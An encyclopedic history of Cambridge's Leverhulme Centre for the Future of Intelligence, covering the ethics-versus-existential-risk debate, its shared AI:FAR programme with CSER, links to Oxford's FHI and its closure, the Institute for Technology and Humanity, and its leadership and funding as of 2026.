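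People whose views differ much more have since found similar agreement. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe where two camps agree. One camp expects AI to transform the world very soon, and the other expects it to spread like earlier technologies. They disagree fundamentally about the long run but share many near-term policy priorities.

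### The charge of distraction

Many ethics scholars have a more basic complaint: talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made this complaint in the *New York Times* in 2016. In a passage that Baum quotes, she wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had drawn in millions of dollars, and called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". By those problems she meant sexism, racism and other discrimination built into software. Bostrom was about to lead CFI's Oxford spoke, and the centre's £10 million grant was the sort of money she had in mind, though the passage does not mention CFI.

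The complaint grew louder in 2023 after two open letters about extreme risks from AI. Sætra and Danaher (2023) list Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and others among the critics. That year *Nature* argued in an editorial, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. *Nature* also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The first point is close to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear about the race narrative, except that *Nature* blamed the doomsday story for feeding the race.

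Häggström reviews two early attempts to test whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. Grunewald tracked attention and funding for AI ethics after the 2023 letters and found that both seemed to have risen substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on ethical problems. Häggström does not think these findings settle the matter. ChatGPT had brought attention to everything connected with AI, which may explain Grunewald's result. Häggström also acknowledges that his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety.

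CFI's history is further evidence against the charge, since the Leverhulme Trust announced a grant in terms of long-term impacts, and that grant helped pay for work on present harms. But one centre's history isn't enough to establish what happened across the field, and the critics can fairly reply that a grant for discrimination research would have paid for more of that research.

### Cave's own views

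In the 2017 interview with Armstrong, Cave ranked a public backlash as high as the risks from the technology itself. He joked that if robots took over the world, it would not be "by knocking the door down", mocking the film version of a takeover without ruling one out. He worried more about dependence on the technology. He said his own doctor already consulted a computer fairly regularly. As diagnostic tools improved, doctors might do little more than type in symptoms and read out the answer, and society might then decide it could do without them. "But then, who does know about medicine?" he asked. He also imagined a prosperous population with no meaningful work, escaping into virtual reality.

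This fear fits neither present-day ethics nor long-term risk. It lies too far ahead for most researchers on bias and privacy, and it doesn't involve the deaths that concern researchers on long-term risk. Cave's view of the backlash could also annoy ethics scholars, because a public that rejects a technology after mass job losses may be acting reasonably. He partly acknowledged this when he called such a reaction "dangerous – or to them dangerous", meaning to the companies.

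In 2023, Cave went too far the other way by calling fears of extinction "exaggerated". He may have meant that the danger is unreal, or only that people overestimate how likely or near it is. He does not seem to have returned to the question publicly in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still use the word.

One could reasonably argue that he should have kept this opinion to himself, because CFI works only if both groups believe the centre takes them seriously. A researcher on extinction risk who reads the remark may wonder how he will judge her next proposal, and officials who come to CFI for a balanced account may wonder whether they are getting one.

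On the other hand, a philosopher who runs a centre on the future of AI would look evasive if he refused to answer the best-known question about it. The bridging paper called for each camp to take the other's work seriously, which does not require sharing its estimates. A director can think a danger overrated and still want good people studying it. This seems the better argument, because CFI kept its long-term safety programme, AI:FAR, after he made the remark. However, CFI runs the programme jointly with CSER, so its survival did not depend on Cave's support alone. CFI needs him to be neutral in how he allocates money and posts, and his interviews are poor evidence of whether he is.

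### The divide in 2026

The words "near-term" and "long-term" no longer describe the dispute well. In 2024 Häggström proposed dropping them because many leading experts thought the decisive breakthrough in AI might come within the decade. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

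People who focus on present-day ethics and people who focus on long-term risk still distrust each other, though timing no longer divides them. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Others have moved somewhat closer to the middle. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take risks on every timescale seriously, but they still see talk of superintelligence as an obstacle to governing AI well.

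In *AI's existential crisis* (October 2026), Mittelstadt and Wachter, two Oxford scholars of technology and ethics, pointed out that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own products. They argued that the public, which "funds and fuels" the technology, should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Both camps could use this argument, because people can make that demand whether they believe the warnings or think they are marketing.

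## Working with CSER and FHI, and joining a larger institute

CFI's founders proposed a new centre rather than trying to enlarge CSER, a Cambridge centre that already studied dangerous AI. The Leverhulme Trust was offering money for new centres, which may have been the deciding reason, but a separate centre also suited the research they planned. Ó hÉigeartaigh said CFI would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and put it "in a broader context", with topics such as different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

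Many of those topics would have looked odd in a centre for existential risk. A psychologist who tests crows would have had to explain how her experiments related to human extinction, and a scholar of robots in fiction would have found that even harder. Some researchers on algorithmic bias thought talk of extinction was a distraction and might have refused to join. With its own name and budget, CFI could recruit such people without asking them to share CSER's priorities.

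The drawback was duplication, because CSER kept working on AI after CFI opened. The University then had two centres studying the risks of AI, and some people worked in both. An official who wanted Cambridge's advice on the subject could reasonably have written to either.

### The programme CFI shares with CSER

Ó hÉigeartaigh was the main link between CSER and CFI, running CSER while leading research at CFI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, remembered him from his Oxford days as "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus". CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* now lists him as CSER's former executive director and a research affiliate. He is CFI's associate director for research strategy and directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of the two centres.

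AI:FAR aims to make the long-term effects of AI safe and beneficial. According to AI: Futures and Responsibility, researchers ask which developments in AI could have extreme or lasting effects, then look for measures that would help in many possible futures. They also work with governments and companies to get the best measures adopted.

John Burden co-directs the programme. Its other researchers have included Haydn Belfield, who works on international security, José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of AI, and Jess Whittlestone, who left in 2021. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Belfield and Kerry McInerney chair a project on the global politics of AI that belongs both to AI:FAR and to the programme on narratives and justice. The project therefore involves researchers on both long-term risk and present injustice.

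CFI lists Cave among AI:FAR's people too, and his known contributions were on ethics. In 2019, he, Rune Nyrup and Whittlestone gave evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards. They argued that public bodies should not automate value judgements. Cave was also the first-named author, with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, of a paper on the ethics of using AI to manage a pandemic.

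Several of the programme's papers are about anticipating problems. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones that would signal a coming breakthrough in AI. According to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Research themes*, the paper won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating progress in AI. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mapped known safety problems onto the different lines of AI research. They did this because researchers often study a problem, such as whether people can interrupt a system, in only one kind of AI, and the answer may not hold for the next kind.

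AI:FAR's researchers also wrote for governments. In 2019 several of them, with outside colleagues, proposed a scheme for international AI governance to a United Nations panel. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Safety, security and risk*, it was one of six submissions, out of 108, that the UN chose for presentation at a town hall meeting. Belfield and Christian Ruhl later warned policymakers about claims of new "arms races", continuing the argument of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper on the AI race. The programme now concentrates on powerful general-purpose AI and the organisations that build it.

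Because the programme is shared, CFI's achievements in AI safety are partly CSER's, and credit is hard to assign. CFI's list of AI:FAR work includes a project on the risks of general AI that CFI labels a CSER project, with money from the Future of Life Institute. CFI also marks Burden and another researcher, Shahar Avin, as CSER staff.

### The ties with Oxford

Oxford and Cambridge had planned a joint centre on AI before the Leverhulme award. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave FHI and CSER £1 million for it, using money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, as reported in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). It was the largest grant in a programme with nearly 300 applicants, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. Bostrom and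 Ó hÉigeartaigh led the centre, which they called the Strategic AI Research Centre.

Its remit was much narrower than CFI's. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the proposal for the centre, promised to focus "explicitly" on long-term impacts. The research would cover what might follow if AI surpassed people in most fields that matter, and what governments and companies could do about the dangers. Because that work was already funded, CFI had less reason to become a third institute for superintelligence and more freedom to study other subjects.

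Bostrom, of FHI, led CFI's Oxford spoke, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, led CFI's horizon-scanning exercise from 2016 to 2019. The exercise covered computer hardware, algorithms, neuroscience, statistics, and changes in politics and industry, since any of these could alter the speed or direction of AI development. According to CFI's page about him, Snyder-Beattie raised more than $3.5 million while he was at FHI.

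The best-known product of these overlapping groups is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper draws on a 2017 workshop and examines how people could use AI to threaten digital, physical and political security. CFI lists it among AI:FAR's papers, and FHI lists it among its key papers.

FHI and CSER have a better claim to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* than CFI does. Its two corresponding authors were Miles Brundage of FHI and Avin of CSER. In its summary of the report, the Centre for the Governance of AI credits FHI, CSER, OpenAI, two American policy organisations and "9 other institutions", but does not name CFI. Cave was not an author, but two people with ties to CFI took part. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a co-author, though the University of Cambridge gave only his CSER title when it publicised the work. Belfield, who was on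 CSER's staff and an associate fellow of CFI when he wrote about the report, described it as something "we" had done.

### The end of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. From 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

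Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, gives more detail. Before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, more than CFI's entire Leverhulme grant, but much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then froze them. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the University in 2021 to escape the restrictions. One administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the University had approved it.

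Sandberg admits that his history is not impartial, and the faculty would presumably tell the story differently. He also concedes that FHI's fast, flexible way of working fitted badly with the rules it had to follow. Even on his account, FHI failed because it could not get on with its host, not because it lacked money or ideas. It could not hire, so it would have shrunk however much money it had.

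CFI's partnership with Oxford also ended around this time. Its website listed Oxford as a partner in early 2023 but only Imperial and Berkeley by mid-2024, and it still lists only those two. There is no public explanation. FHI's closure alone does not explain the change, because Price had named the Oxford Martin School as the partner, and the school stayed open after FHI closed. The Imperial spoke was active in late 2023, when Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, was spending two days a week there helping engineers apply the centre's ideas.

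### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

On 21 November 2023, five months before FHI closed, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), with Cave as director. The institute contains CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), where researchers build AI systems as well as study them. One of CHIA's doctoral students, for example, was improving "eye typing", which lets people with severe physical disabilities communicate by moving their eyes.

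CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, wanted the people developing AI to work with those studying its consequences. CFI had been trying to arrange this since 2016, but two of its best-known AI researchers, Russell and Shanahan, worked at other universities. ITH put a centre of engineers in the same institute as CFI.

Cave said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that the last industrial revolution had fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion as well as raising incomes. He thought people had become used to rapid changes in technology but still found it hard to imagine their political systems changing. He told BBC News that the results could include "the collapse of democracy and all-out war". That same year he had called fears of extinction exaggerated, so he evidently took catastrophe seriously but expected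 it to come through politics.

He also argued, on practical grounds, that legislators need to know what AI may be able to do in five or ten years, or "we risk regulating redundant technology". That time frame is close to the medium term that Prunkl and Whittlestone had recommended to researchers three years earlier.

The three centres merged only partly. They gained a common director and a common home in the School of Arts and Humanities, and planned new degrees and joint research on subjects such as the misuse of generative AI. But they kept their own names and research programmes, and CSER and CHIA kept their own directors. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* says that housing the centres together "fosters collaboration". CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) describes a more ambitious mission of integrating knowledge from different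 disciplines and technologies.

Joining the institute is better seen as a way to keep the benefits of the 2015 decision to separate CFI from CSER, with fewer of the drawbacks, than as a reversal of it. After seven years CFI had its own staff, degrees and reputation, and was unlikely to be mistaken for a branch of CSER. A shared institute could reduce the duplication without requiring a scholar of AI narratives to describe her work as existential risk research. For Cave the new post was a promotion but a familiar kind of job, since he needed cooperation from CSER's director, the historian Matthew Connelly, and from Korhonen, who each had their own centre to run.

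### New leaders in 2026

Cave now co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) with Korhonen. The institute lists him as co-director and as academic director of CFI. The University of Cambridge called Korhonen the institute's co-director in early 2026, when it announced that she would join a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

The date Cave became academic director is unclear. Price left that post in October 2021. An undated event biography describes Cave as academic director of CFI and "Director" of ITH, which suggests he took the CFI title after ITH's launch in November 2023 but before Korhonen became co-director.

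Rachel Adams succeeded Cave as CFI's executive director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's undated announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*, says she was starting "this week" and was online by March 2026. She may not have taken over directly from Cave, since the University advertised for temporary cover in the post during 2025.

Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance and is still its chief executive, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. She helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about global inequality. The job had become much more senior by the time she was appointed. The University hired Cave as a senior research associate to set up a centre with no staff, while Adams joined as a research professor who already led her own organisation.

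CSER has a new director too, Sonja Amadae. In 2019 she and Avin wrote a paper about machine learning and nuclear weapons, which CFI also lists among AI:FAR's work.

### Money after the Leverhulme grant

Adams took over as the ten-year grant was running out. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly announced a replacement grant. The Leverhulme Trust still funds research centres, but in its 2025 round it put £30 million into three new ones, according to Edinburgh Law School.

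CFI is looking for money elsewhere. The University of Cambridge invites support from "philanthropic donors and companies" on its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Universities appeal for funds for almost everything they do, so this is not a sign of crisis. CFI also has project grants and teaches two master's courses, the older of which had attracted students from most of the large technology companies by 2023. The share of fee income that reaches the centre is not public.

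Company funding would be the most awkward replacement for the Leverhulme grant. The Leverhulme Trust sells no AI, but a technology company that funded CFI's core staff would be paying people to judge its own products. Project grants avoid some of this problem but bring back the short contracts that the founders hoped a ten-year grant would end. There are no published figures for how many posts the Leverhulme money still supports, so outsiders cannot tell how much of CFI's work depends on replacing it.
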